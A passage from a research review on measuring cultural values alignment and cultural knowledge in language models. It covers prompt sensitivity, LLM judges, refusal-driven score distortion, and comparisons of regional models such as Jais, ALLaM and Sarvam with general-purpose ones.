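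Neither result is clearly correct, since GPT-4o may have learned in training that neutrality is the acceptable reply. A critic could still publish the first result and a developer the second, both using real data.

A builder could use the same freedom to make an assistant look well aligned. Two orders of options, two reply formats and three prompt tones give twelve versions of one test, and the builder could publish only the highest score. Dropping questions on which the assistant scores poorly would raise it further. Khan and colleagues recommend that testers register their design before running the test, and that someone else then look for conditions under which the result fails. They also concede that their experiments were narrow and that the three assumptions may hold in particular circumstances.

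### Do newer models give steadier answers?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed up by testing twelve models. Most were small or dated from 2024, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked ten survey questions in 30 wordings, which varied the tone and the description of the imagined respondent. For each model and question, they added the variation between repeated runs to the variation between wordings, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. The measure is strict on questions where the models mostly agree, because even a little noise can then push the ratio above 1.

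Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded the limit on one question in ten, and GPT-4o on six in ten. Claude's answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable still differed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, although the standard deviation of the answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular they are and by how much their people value self-expression over economic and physical security. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. All ten models with a position on the map were still in its self-expressive half, including those developed in China. The finding that models lean toward self-expression therefore seems solid, at least for questions in English, but a claim that one of them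 is closer to Sweden than to Germany would need much better evidence.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *GYROval*. They gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 224 short dilemmas with two defensible options each. They varied the topic and the model's role, and for 11 models also the language (English or Russian) and the randomness setting. The ranking of the models, from more traditional to more secular and from more obedient to more freedom-minded, was more consistent than chance under every change, but the scores themselves changed a lot. On average, models picked the secular or freedom-minded option 57% of the time when acting for someone and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour.

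Builders can therefore trust a comparison of two assistants under identical conditions more than either assistant's score. But rankings have limits too. Models in the middle moved by as many as 15 places between roles. Didenko and colleagues also used only one wording and one order of options in the main test, so it did not cover the kind of change that caused trouble for Khan and colleagues. The secular or freedom-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where they could identify the direction automatically, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more liberal than it is. Because no people answered the dilemmas, the test cannot show which model fits Russians best.

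Surveys of people have a similar weakness. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a debate over whether a question measures the same thing in different cultures (measurement invariance). If "respect for authority" makes people think of parents in one country and the police in another, a model could match both countries' average answers without reflecting either country's views.

### Open-ended answers

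Questionnaires ask a model to rate things like the importance of family from 1 to 4, which users seldom do. Users are more likely to ask for advice, for example about a parent, and the reply may express values that no questionnaire covers. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), an early comparison of American and Chinese models, concluded from a small sample that written answers are a more valid measure than closed questions.

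*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for measuring values in models with downloadable weights. Given the same situations, the models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own. Ten basic values were then ranked by how strongly the models expressed them in each format. Across the 17 model set-ups with enough data, the ranking from ratings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from choices, but only 0.43 with the ranking from written answers. A survey score is therefore weak evidence about the advice a model will write. Similarly, people's questionnaire answers in the Re³Culture dataset barely predicted which value they put first in a concrete case.

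Written answers have to be scored, and the result can depend on the scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers on the same texts and compared four of them with the fifth. The leading value matched in 31% to 82% of answers, depending on the scorer. Some of the gap between formats may therefore come from the scoring rather than the models.

### Human raters and model judges

Members of the community can judge a written answer directly, and they notice things that surveys don't cover. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score 199 AI-generated illustrated stories about living with diabetes. The raters considered names and foods, and whether these suited the place and the occasion. However, about four raters per community are too few to show how opinion divides within it, and each rater had to practise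 on 20 stories before scoring about 40 more.

Many researchers therefore use another language model as the judge. It scores answers against a scoring guide, at little cost and as often as the tester likes. Ochieng and colleagues tried five such judges on their stories. The judges' scores correlated closely with the raters' for Luo stories (0.82 to 0.89) and less closely for Hausa stories (0.67 to 0.80). For AmaXhosa stories, no judge showed a statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. For Xichangana stories, which were in Portuguese, the judges scored 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. A builder who checked a judge only against Luo raters would not have found these problems.

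*JuICE* (2026) tested how well AI judges find cultural and linguistic errors. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked these errors in 1,050 AI replies. The speakers missed some, and the final set includes errors that only a model had flagged and the speakers then confirmed. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were real errors. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. The judges were better at finding checkable mistakes than errors of association, such as a story that used jasmine as a pleasant city smell when many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

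Judges do better on narrower tasks. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two judges decided whether a reply followed a norm the researchers had already written down. They agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time and were usually stricter when they disagreed. But a judge working from a list of norms may miss a problem that nobody knew to include. *CURE* (2025) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 between its judge and trained annotators. More than a third of their serious disagreements concerned distinctions between subgroups, which matter a great deal for an assistant whose users differ by region or generation.

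The choice of judge can change the result. *InsideOut* (2025) tested seven models as judges of whether an interview script took an insider's or an outsider's view of a culture. Their agreement with two experts ranged from −0.16, which is worse than chance, to 0.53. The experts' agreement with each other was only about 0.60, so no model could have fully matched both.

*Jury Duty* (2026) points out that saying a judge model agrees with "humans" doesn't specify which humans. A judge that matches American raters may mark down a reply that Koreans would like, and if a developer trains on its scores, the next model learns the same preference. A judge may also favor answers from an assistant built on the same base model. In Chetvergov and colleagues' tests, every model set-up with enough data preferred its own earlier answer to the alternatives. The models weren't judging other models' work, but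 builders whose assistant runs on Claude still have reason to be wary of a test that Claude grades.

### How refusals distort the scores

Most scoring methods leave out questions that the model declines to answer. Suppose one assistant answers six easy questions with an average score of 0.85 and refuses four sensitive ones. Its reported score is 0.85. A second assistant does equally well on the six and answers the other four with an average of 0.60. Its reported score is only 0.75, even though it answered more questions.

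Models often refuse the questions on which communities differ most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, refused Nguyen and Ahmad's questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings. AceGPT, which its developers adapted for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. As a result, neither model could be placed on the cultural map. Zahraei and colleagues asked models sensitive questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The answers were most accurate for Palestine, but the models also refused questions about Palestine most often, 35% of the time, so a ranking based on answers alone would make Palestinians look like the best-served users.

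When an assistant refuses a question, testers can only guess at the missing answer. As an illustration only, Nguyen and Ahmad counted AceGPT's refusal as a middling answer, and the model's results were then close to those of East Asian and Eastern European countries. Comparing two assistants only on questions that both answered is fairer, but it removes the sensitive questions altogether. Testers should at least publish the refusal rate for each topic beside the score.

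When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues also read the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers and compared them with the survey results. This can help a builder work out whether a model lacks a community's view or has learned not to state it, although the probabilities for any single question shift when the tester relabels the options.

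## Do specialised models fit a community's values better than general ones?

In the comparisons published so far, specialised models mostly do not fit a community's values better than general ones. Regional models for Arabic speakers and for Indians matched local survey answers no better than general-purpose models of similar size, and often worse. These studies test the models without the databases, search tools and system prompts that a product such as Latimer or Aisha adds.

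### Distance from public opinion

The largest comparison covers 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Zahraei and colleagues asked 26 models 864 questions and compared the replies with 1.53 million human answers from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They class five of the models as Arabic-specialised: ALLaM-7B from Saudi Arabia, FANAR from Qatar, Jais 2 from the United Arab Emirates, and two sizes of Aya Expanse. Aya Expanse is a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, so it fits the group only loosely.

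The five specialised models answered further from local opinion than most of the others. When models answered as nationals of each country, the specialised ones missed the country's mean answer by an average of 0.291 of the scale, compared with 0.263 for the 12 general-purpose models at the same stage of training. On a ten-point question, those errors are about 2.6 and 2.4 points. The specialised models also had larger errors when the prompt named no nationality (0.317 against 0.292) and when it asked how an average national would answer (0.272 against 0.250).

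The difference is small, but model size does not explain it. The specialised models ALLaM-7B, Jais 2 and the smaller Aya have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their errors when answering as nationals ranged from 0.285 to 0.292. Four general-purpose models of that size had lower errors, between 0.241 and 0.263.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, found much the same in India. They compared six Indian models with six global ones, most of them similar in size, on 94 opinion questions that divide Indians from Americans. For each question they calculated which country's answers a model resembled more:

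$$\text{tilt} = \frac{\text{similarity to India} - \text{similarity to US}}{1 - \text{similarity of India to US}}$$

Similarity is 1 minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the denominator is the largest possible gap between a model's similarity to one country and its similarity to the other. The tilt score runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). If Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.6, the largest possible gap is 0.4, so a model whose similarity to the Americans is 0.1 higher than its similarity to the Indians has a tilt of −0.25.

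No Indian model leaned toward India by a statistically significant amount. Sarvam-M, the most capable of them, leaned 22% of the way toward American opinion, further than the French Mistral model it was fine-tuned from. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% "very bad". Among Americans, 63% said "very bad", and Sarvam-M gave that answer 98% of the time. American answers to this question were therefore closer to Indian opinion than Sarvam-M's were, though a developer may have good reasons not to build a model that endorses military rule. When Agarwal and colleagues used plain English prompts, the United States also lay closer to India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than any of the six Indian models did.

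Three of the smaller Indian models showed almost no tilt toward either India or the United States before the researchers adjusted for how far the two countries disagree, whereas every global model they could score leaned American. The difference might be a real gain from training on Indian data, but a weak model that answers almost at random would also show almost no tilt, because it would resemble neither country.

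These regional models are all small. Yao and colleagues compared newer and larger models with the people they had sampled in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They tested nine general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-v4-pro, and five regional models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They also made 22 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning each for one country on one of six datasets, with 222 to 2,060 examples.

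Telling models which culture or person to represent brought all three groups closer to the community on a questionnaire about basic values, but random samples of the community's own members still matched the full group of participants substantially better. The samples contained 20% to 80% of the participants, so the smallest Japanese one had about 37 people. The comparison slightly favours the human samples, since each was part of the full group it had to match. Still, Yao and colleagues do not report that regional or fine-tuned models closed the gap, and a builder who can recruit a few dozen people should probably ask them before relying on any model to represent the community's values.

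The simulated members were also too similar to one another, and in most cases closer to adults under 45 than to older ones. In Singapore they resembled Chinese, Indian and Malay participants more than Eurasians. Some of the fine-tuning data could only make the members more alike, because the team reduced two of the survey datasets to each country's most common answer, so the model could not learn from them how many people answered differently.

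On a second questionnaire, role-playing brought the general-purpose models' answers closer to the participants', but it did not consistently bring the models' rankings of values for specific situations closer to people's rankings.

### Refusals on sensitive questions

These distances are of little use for subjects on which models often decline to answer. Zahraei and colleagues therefore sorted their questions into 47 benign, 788 moderate and 29 sensitive ones, the last group covering subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused sensitive questions 23.9% of the time and benign ones 12.4% of the time.

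ALLaM-7B, a specialised model, had the largest gap, refusing sensitive questions 37.6 points more often than benign ones. GPT-5 had the lowest, refusing sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones. It was also the most accurate on sensitive questions, with an alignment score of 0.756 out of 1 when the prompt asked about an average national.

The other specialised models may not share ALLaM-7B's habit, though. An AI judge had decided which replies were refusals, and when three people checked 500 of those refusals, they found a real answer in 136. Many of the 136 began by saying that the model had no opinions or survey data, then gave a number anyway. Correcting the labels cut FANAR's excess from 20.5 points to 1.9 and the smaller Aya's from 27.3 to 11.6. The other models' figures changed little or rose slightly.

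A model with a high refusal rate may still fit its community's values. ALLaM's developers may have wanted it to avoid subjects they think unsuitable for a public chatbot, and some users may agree. The surveys can't settle this because they measure people's views on homosexuality, not whether people want an assistant to discuss it.

### Declining to state a view, or getting it wrong

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have learned what people in the country think about it. When models refused to answer the sensitive questions, Zahraei and colleagues inferred the hidden answers from the models' probabilities. On these questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely.

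Researchers who tested models on 29 sensitive questions concluded that the models fail in two ways. In suppression, a model can estimate local opinion fairly accurately but declines to state it. In representational bias, it answers readily but gets local opinion wrong. The researchers found suppression on 11 questions and representational bias on nine, and models handled the other nine well. ALLaM-7B showed suppression when it refused to say, as a Qatari, whether it would support a woman as head of government. When the prompt asked how an average Qatari would respond, it gave 2 on a four-point scale, almost exactly the survey mean.

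If a model already represents a community's values accurately, gathering more local data wastes money, but changing the prompt or the preference training may help. If it represents them wrongly, a new prompt will mostly make it give the wrong answer more often.

The evidence for the distinction is suggestive but thin, since it comes from 29 questions. When the team used AI judges to assemble a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the hidden answers were no longer more accurate on average, although their full distribution was still closer to the human one. Models refused more often on homosexuality (42%) than on gender equality (22%), but when they answered, their accuracy was 0.58 on both. This only partly supports the team's description of homosexuality as a subject that models represent reasonably well but refuse to discuss, and gender equality as one that they discuss readily but misrepresent.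 A builder should therefore check individual questions before deciding which kind of failure an assistant has.

The form of the question also changed the result. Models refused 24.1% of sensitive questions when told to be a national of the country and 17.6% when asked about an average national, so role-play itself seems to trigger some refusals. Asking about an average national also gave more accurate averages, but it concentrated the answers around the mean, and their distribution was slightly further from the human one (a divergence of 0.451 against 0.435). That form is therefore better for finding the typical view but worse for finding how opinion divides.

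### Asking in the community's own language

In the Middle East study, switching from English to the local language lowered the alignment score by 0.050 on average, and nearly all 26 models did worse. This average gives equal weight to Arabic, Persian and Turkish, so it overstates the loss for most of the region. In Arabic, the language of 14 of the 16 countries, the loss was only 0.016 when models answered as nationals and 0.033 when they described an average national. The largest loss, 0.092, was in Persian.

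Zahraei and colleagues could not tell whether the models understood the culture less well in these languages or just had more trouble understanding the questions. ALLaM and FANAR declined less than models trained mainly on English, as one would expect if language ability is part of the cause.

Models' answers also varied less between countries when the prompts were in Arabic. Models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English, although survey responses from these countries differ considerably. Specialisation seems to have reduced this effect, as the variation between countries shrank by 51.9% in Llama 3.1 8B but only 22.6% in the specialised ALLaM-7B. For an Iraqi or Sudanese user, an assistant that can distinguish between the two countries may be more useful than one that matches the regional average slightly better.

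Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models' average tilt only 0.06 toward Indian opinion. Two of the models then leaned toward India by small but statistically significant amounts, 7% and 4%.

### Does a model take on the values of the country that made it?

Governments that fund national models often hope these models will share the nation's values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) offers some support. The team collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed. The same models had already scored what agreement with each statement would imply on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The American models generally wanted to ban unpaid internships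 and the Chinese ones did not, which the team interprets as greater Chinese acceptance of hierarchy. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do in Hofstede's data.

But the headline comparison uses only statements on which the two groups responded differently, and it scores disagreement as the exact opposite of agreement. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, they therefore get opposite scores, and the comparison shows a wide gap even if such statements are rare. This makes the size of the gap uninformative, though its direction is still informative.

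Across all the statements, however, the American and Chinese models differed little on average. On a scale from −2 to 2, the gap between the two countries' averages was at most 0.23 on any dimension, and almost zero on attitudes to uncertainty. On five of the six dimensions, the two American models differed from each other by more than the national averages did, and so did the two Chinese models. On indulgence, for instance, DeepSeek scored 0.11 and Qwen −0.70, while the national averages were only 0.14 apart. DeepSeek also resembled the American models in its low acceptance of hierarchy. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect different, equally valid sides of Chinese culture. That is possible, but with only two models from each country, differences between companies could easily be mistaken for national ones.

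The translations and labels also have problems. Google Translate produced the Chinese versions, and no Chinese speaker checked them. The four people who reviewed a sample of the scores came from American and European backgrounds, so nobody from China confirmed that agreeing with a given statement means the same thing in China as it does in the West.

To tell whether Chinese models fit Chinese people's values, researchers have to compare the models' answers with Chinese people's answers. A real difference between Chinese and American models would not be enough. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. They used a moral foundations questionnaire answered by about 500 people in each country, and 19 World Values Survey questions about what is justifiable, answered by more than 2,300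 people in each country. After removing each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, they measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings resembled each person's.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. When the researchers also varied the language and told models that they were Chinese or American, each of those changes had about five times the effect of the developer's country, but none of the three factors came close to making the models answer more like Chinese people.

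The moral-foundations questionnaire is weaker evidence because it separates the two countries poorly. Even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, although the models leaned far more strongly toward the American answers. The World Values Survey result depends heavily on a few subjects. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. If anything, the Chinese models gave slightly more accepting answers about homosexuality than the American ones.

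*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also supports this. Of eight models tested without a cultural prompt, DeepSeek V3.1 came closest to American scores, while DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China's, by more than 40 points per dimension on average. However, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, came closest to Iran, which is a reason not to read too much into a model's nearest country.

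These findings are compatible with those of Negru and colleagues. A Chinese model can be slightly closer to Chinese values than an American one and still match Americans' values better than Chinese people's. A government that pays for a domestic model may gain control over data, supply and the topics the model refuses to discuss, but the model will not necessarily reflect the values of the country's citizens.

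### Why specialisation has added so little

Larger models do not always fit a community's values better. Among the 17 preference-trained models of published size in the Middle East study, size was not significantly related to how often they refused sensitive questions. GPT-5 was the most accurate on sensitive questions, but across all the questions about average nationals, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters came closer to the survey means (an error of 0.232 against 0.242). The specialised Arabic and Indian models in these studies had at most 32 billion parameters, so specialisation may still work better in very large models.

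Safety training is a better explanation for the refusals. The developers of OLMo 3, an American open model, released it at several stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could test the 32-billion-parameter version at different stages. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after instruction training, 18.6% after preference training, and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy when it did answer rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then hardly changed, so the refusals seem to be learned behaviour rather than a sign of lost knowledge. A regional developer who starts from a finished general-purpose model, or copies its training recipe, may end up with a model that behaves the same way.

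The same process may pass on values. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers everywhere train models to be harmless. The models and the American participants both rated care, or the avoidance of harm, above every other moral foundation, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. A Chinese company that trains its model to be harmless in the standard way could therefore bring it closer to American values without meaning to.

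Some specialised models are also built on base models from other countries. Sarvam-M started from Mistral's weights, and the names of two regional models in the Asian comparison, GPT-OSS-Swallow and Qwen-SEA-LION, show their American and Chinese origins. A few thousand or even a few million local examples have to compete with what the base model learned from trillions of fragments of text. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) likewise warns that fine-tuning on a country's data does not guarantee that a model will understand that country better.

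Training the base model at home, as South Korea's government is encouraging companies to do, removes only part of this inheritance. Chinese developers have trained their own base models for years. Haslett and colleagues suspect that American values reach these models through the English half of the web and through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling GPT models. Since companies rarely disclose their training data, outsiders cannot tell how much each source contributes. A Korean developer that wants a different result would need to consider where its training text and preference ratings come from, as well as who owns the model.

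## Do specialised models know a community's language and culture better?

Regional models sometimes answer questions about their own region more accurately than general-purpose models of similar size, but in most published comparisons the strongest general-purpose models are more accurate than both. These questions have correct answers, on subjects such as a country's history, customs and laws, so accuracy on them is part of task performance, not values fit.

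### Exam questions from six countries

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about China, France, Norway, South Korea, Thailand and the United States, in each country's main language. The 100 to 227 questions per language came mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the four great holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

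The regional models mostly scored lower than GPT-4o. In Korean, GPT-4o answered 87.6% of the questions correctly and Naver's HyperCLOVA X answered 71.7%. In Thai, GPT-4o scored 72.7% and Typhoon, which a Thai company adapted from Meta's Llama 3, scored 45.8%. The exception was Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3% and GPT-4o scored 81.7%, a difference of about four questions.

Typhoon has only 8 billion parameters, so comparing it with the Llama 3 model of the same size is a fairer test of the adaptation. Llama 3 scored 47.1% in Thai, slightly more than Typhoon. Nordic-Llama3, a Swedish adaptation for the Nordic languages, scored 61.4% in Norwegian against Llama 3's 62.4%. The gaps are about three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian, so neither adaptation seems to have added any exam knowledge. Local training may have helped more in Korean, which Llama 3's developers had not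 trained it to handle. LG's Exaone scored 44.8% in Korean, the best result among the small models, and Llama 3 scored 37.9%.

Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it. They read answers to questions about local customs and continuations of passages from well-known national novels. For cultural fit in Korean, GPT-4o scored higher than HyperCLOVA X on the answers (4.8 against 4.3) but lower on the stories (4.3 against 4.7). In Thai, GPT-4o scored 4.0 and Typhoon 3.0 on both tasks. But Typhoon's Thai answers scored 3.0 for fluency while Llama 3's scored 1.0, an improvement that the exam could not measure. With only two or three raters per language on average, differences of half a point mean little.

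Several of the regional models were also easier to trick into harmful replies than general-purpose ones. All ten models date from around 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

### Current regional models

Arabic has the strongest current regional model in these comparisons. *Jais 3* (2026), a report by the models' developers at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi and their partners, describes six models adapted from the general-purpose K2 Horizon family. On Arabic tests of general ability, local knowledge, dialect and long conversations, each scored 9 to 35 points higher than the K2 Horizon model it started from. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 but trailed the most capable models available.

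*Jais 2* (2026), an earlier report, found that the family's 70-billion-parameter model had the highest average score on four benchmarks of Arabic culture among the models its developers tested. A smaller Jais 2 model did poorly on Arab public opinion, so developers can apparently teach a model facts about a region without bringing it closer to the region's opinions, although the two sizes may behave differently.

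Jais 3 also guesses less than its rivals. With long reasoning switched on, it declined to answer at least 68% of the Arabic factual questions it did not get right, compared with under 2% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jais 3 gives fewer correct answers because of this caution, which mostly disappears when it reasons only briefly. The questions are Arabic versions of a general English set, so Jais 3 may not be as cautious about local customs. Someone asking about an unfamiliar burial rite might still prefer an assistant that declines to answer over one that guesses.

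*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) compares AI Singapore's models for Southeast Asia with the Nvidia Nemotron models they were adapted from. Most of its culture score comes from *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests whether a model can infer how culturally specific things relate to one another. A score of 0 means no better than guessing. The 120-billion-parameter version outscored the original in all seven languages, including Filipino (72 against 53), Tamil (47 against 19) and Burmese (38 against 0).

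The 30-billion-parameter version outscored both comparable Nemotron models in Filipino, Indonesian and Malay. In Thai it scored 49, below their 51 and 66, and in Burmese it did no better than guessing. Regional text may not explain all of the gains, because AI Singapore also trained both versions on feedback from a much larger general-purpose Nemotron. The published results include no comparison with frontier models.

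Results for India are less favourable. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Sarvam 30B, an Indian model, with Google's Gemma 4 31B on factual questions in ten languages. Gemma led in every language, scoring 57% to 67% against Sarvam's 33% to 49%. Sarvam uses only some of its parameters for each fragment of text, so the models are less evenly matched than their similar sizes suggest. An older Gemma model graded the answers, which may have biased the results towards Gemma, but that would hardly explain so wide a gap.

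*Inspect India Evals* (2026) found the opposite for an earlier Indian model. Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian cultural knowledge, while four older general-purpose models scored 10% to 30%. But every score is a multiple of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten questions. Developers' own figures are also inconclusive. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers report most results themselves and use different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

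### The home advantage of large developers

Chinese companies' models still do well on questions about China. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 large models on 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. The score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong answers and frequent refusals. In Chinese, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro scored 55.7, well above GPT-5.5's 44.5 and just below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 56.8. In Korean, Doubao scored 34.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 62.4.

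Some of the researchers work for ByteDance, but the way they chose questions probably did not help Doubao. They tested draft questions on Doubao, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and considered revising or replacing any that these models answered too easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a bigger concern because it graded all the answers, including its own. However, it had a reference answer for each question, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging quality would.

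Among very small models, the French-oriented CroissantLLM also did better on the 84 French questions than a Qwen model with the same 1.7 billion parameters. CroissantLLM answered about 11 correctly and Qwen about three. Both got too few right to be much use to someone asking about France. GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 on the same questions.

### Faults in the questions

A difference of a few points between two models may come from errors in the test. The Jais 3 team used three frontier models to review questions that at least one strong model had answered wrongly, and removed those that all three flagged as seriously flawed. It removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). For about half of the removed items, at least two of the reviewing models marked the official answer as wrong.

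In one arithmetic problem, a girl practises writing out the alphabet, and the model has to work out her total number of letters. The official answer, 130, assumes the 26 letters of English, but an Arabic reader would naturally count 28 and get 140. Faulty questions can lower a model's score considerably. Removing them from one medical test raised the largest Jais 3 model's score by nearly 14 points.

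This method has its own bias on cultural questions. If all three reviewers share a mistaken belief about an Arab custom, they could remove a good question because its official answer contradicts that belief. Arabic speakers checked a random sample of the removals, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

### Facts that only local sources record

Models know a country's widely documented facts better than those recorded mainly in local sources. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and separated widely documented regional facts, such as major historical events, from facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and the names of traditional instruments. Four frontier models were on average 14.5 points less accurate on the local-source questions. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, fell from 83.3%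 to 67.0%.

For 13.6% of the regional questions, the tested models as a group did no better than guessing in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of these questions. A specialised assistant could be most useful here, since switching to a different general-purpose model is unlikely to help.

General-purpose models have similar gaps in India's smaller languages. In *IndicParam* (2025), Gemini 2.5 answered 54.9% of questions correctly across four Indian languages with relatively little digital text, and GPT-5 answered 44.9% correctly. Newer models probably do better, but these scores leave a lot of room for a good local model to improve on them.

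### The masked advantage

A model that answers a question about Nepal incorrectly in Nepali may lack the relevant knowledge, or its Nepali may be too weak for it to use that knowledge. Comparing its scores in Nepali and English does not separate these causes. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them with 79 models and 13 languages.

The researchers first tested models on 2,058 culture-neutral questions per language, taken from an academic test with parallel translations. Knowledge of a particular country should not help with these, so the gap between a model's performance in the local language and in English should reflect its command of the two languages. They then asked culture-specific questions from local exams, in both the original language and English translation. The gap on these questions reflects the same difference in language skill plus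 any benefit of using the local language to recall local knowledge. Subtracting the first gap from the second should leave only that benefit.

The subtraction would be unreliable with ordinary percentages, because the cultural questions might simply be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an item-response model, a statistical method that psychologists use to compare people who have taken different exams. It gives each question a difficulty, *b*, and each test-taker an ability, *θ*, on the same scale:

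$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

An AI model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Here each question kept the same difficulty in both languages, and each AI model received four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language.

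The results for Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest digital resources in the study, show how the calculation works. On culture-neutral questions, the models' ability was 1.22 units lower in the local language than in English. On culture-specific questions, it was only 0.27 units lower. The difference is

$$-0.27 - (-1.22) = 0.95$$

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English. A drop of 1.22 units would reduce that chance to 54%, and a drop of 0.27 to 75%. Models still do better in English on both types of question, but using the local language lowers accuracy on cultural questions much less than the models' weak grasp of that language would suggest. Zhang and colleagues call this a masked advantage, because poor language skills hide it in the raw scores.

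The table below shows the averages for all 13 languages, which the researchers grouped by digital resources. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

| Languages | Gap on culture-neutral questions | Gap on culture-specific questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
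| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

In the main grid of general-purpose models and languages, the difference was positive in 98% of cases. Models always answered the neutral questions better in English than in the other language, even when that language was Chinese or French.

### How much of the advantage is real?

Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers built the test. The neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English. Anything lost in translation therefore lowers local-language scores on the neutral questions and English scores on the cultural ones, and both effects make the final difference larger. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions and discarded poor ones, but even a good translation can lose a clue in a local name.

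Guessing may also inflate the difference. The formula allows the chance of a correct answer to fall toward zero, but guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time. If the cultural questions are harder, weak models' scores on them start closer to 25% and can drop less when the language changes, which makes the second gap look smaller. This effect should be limited because Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored below 35% on any set of questions.

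The accuracy figures in INCLUDE-2.0 allow a rough check, because its neutral and regional questions all come from local exams and a model translated all of them into English. On facts found mainly in local sources, the four frontier models scored 6 to 12 points higher in the original language than in English. On neutral questions, this gap ranged from −1 to +6 points. Subtracting the neutral-question gap leaves an advantage of 5 to 8 points for the original language on facts found mainly in local sources, and a difference of less than one point in either direction on widely documented regional facts.

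This pattern supports a narrower version of the masked advantage. The local language seems to help mainly with knowledge that people have recorded in it, and much less with facts that English sources also cover. Translation could still explain part of the result, because the names of folk practices are harder to translate than the names of wars.

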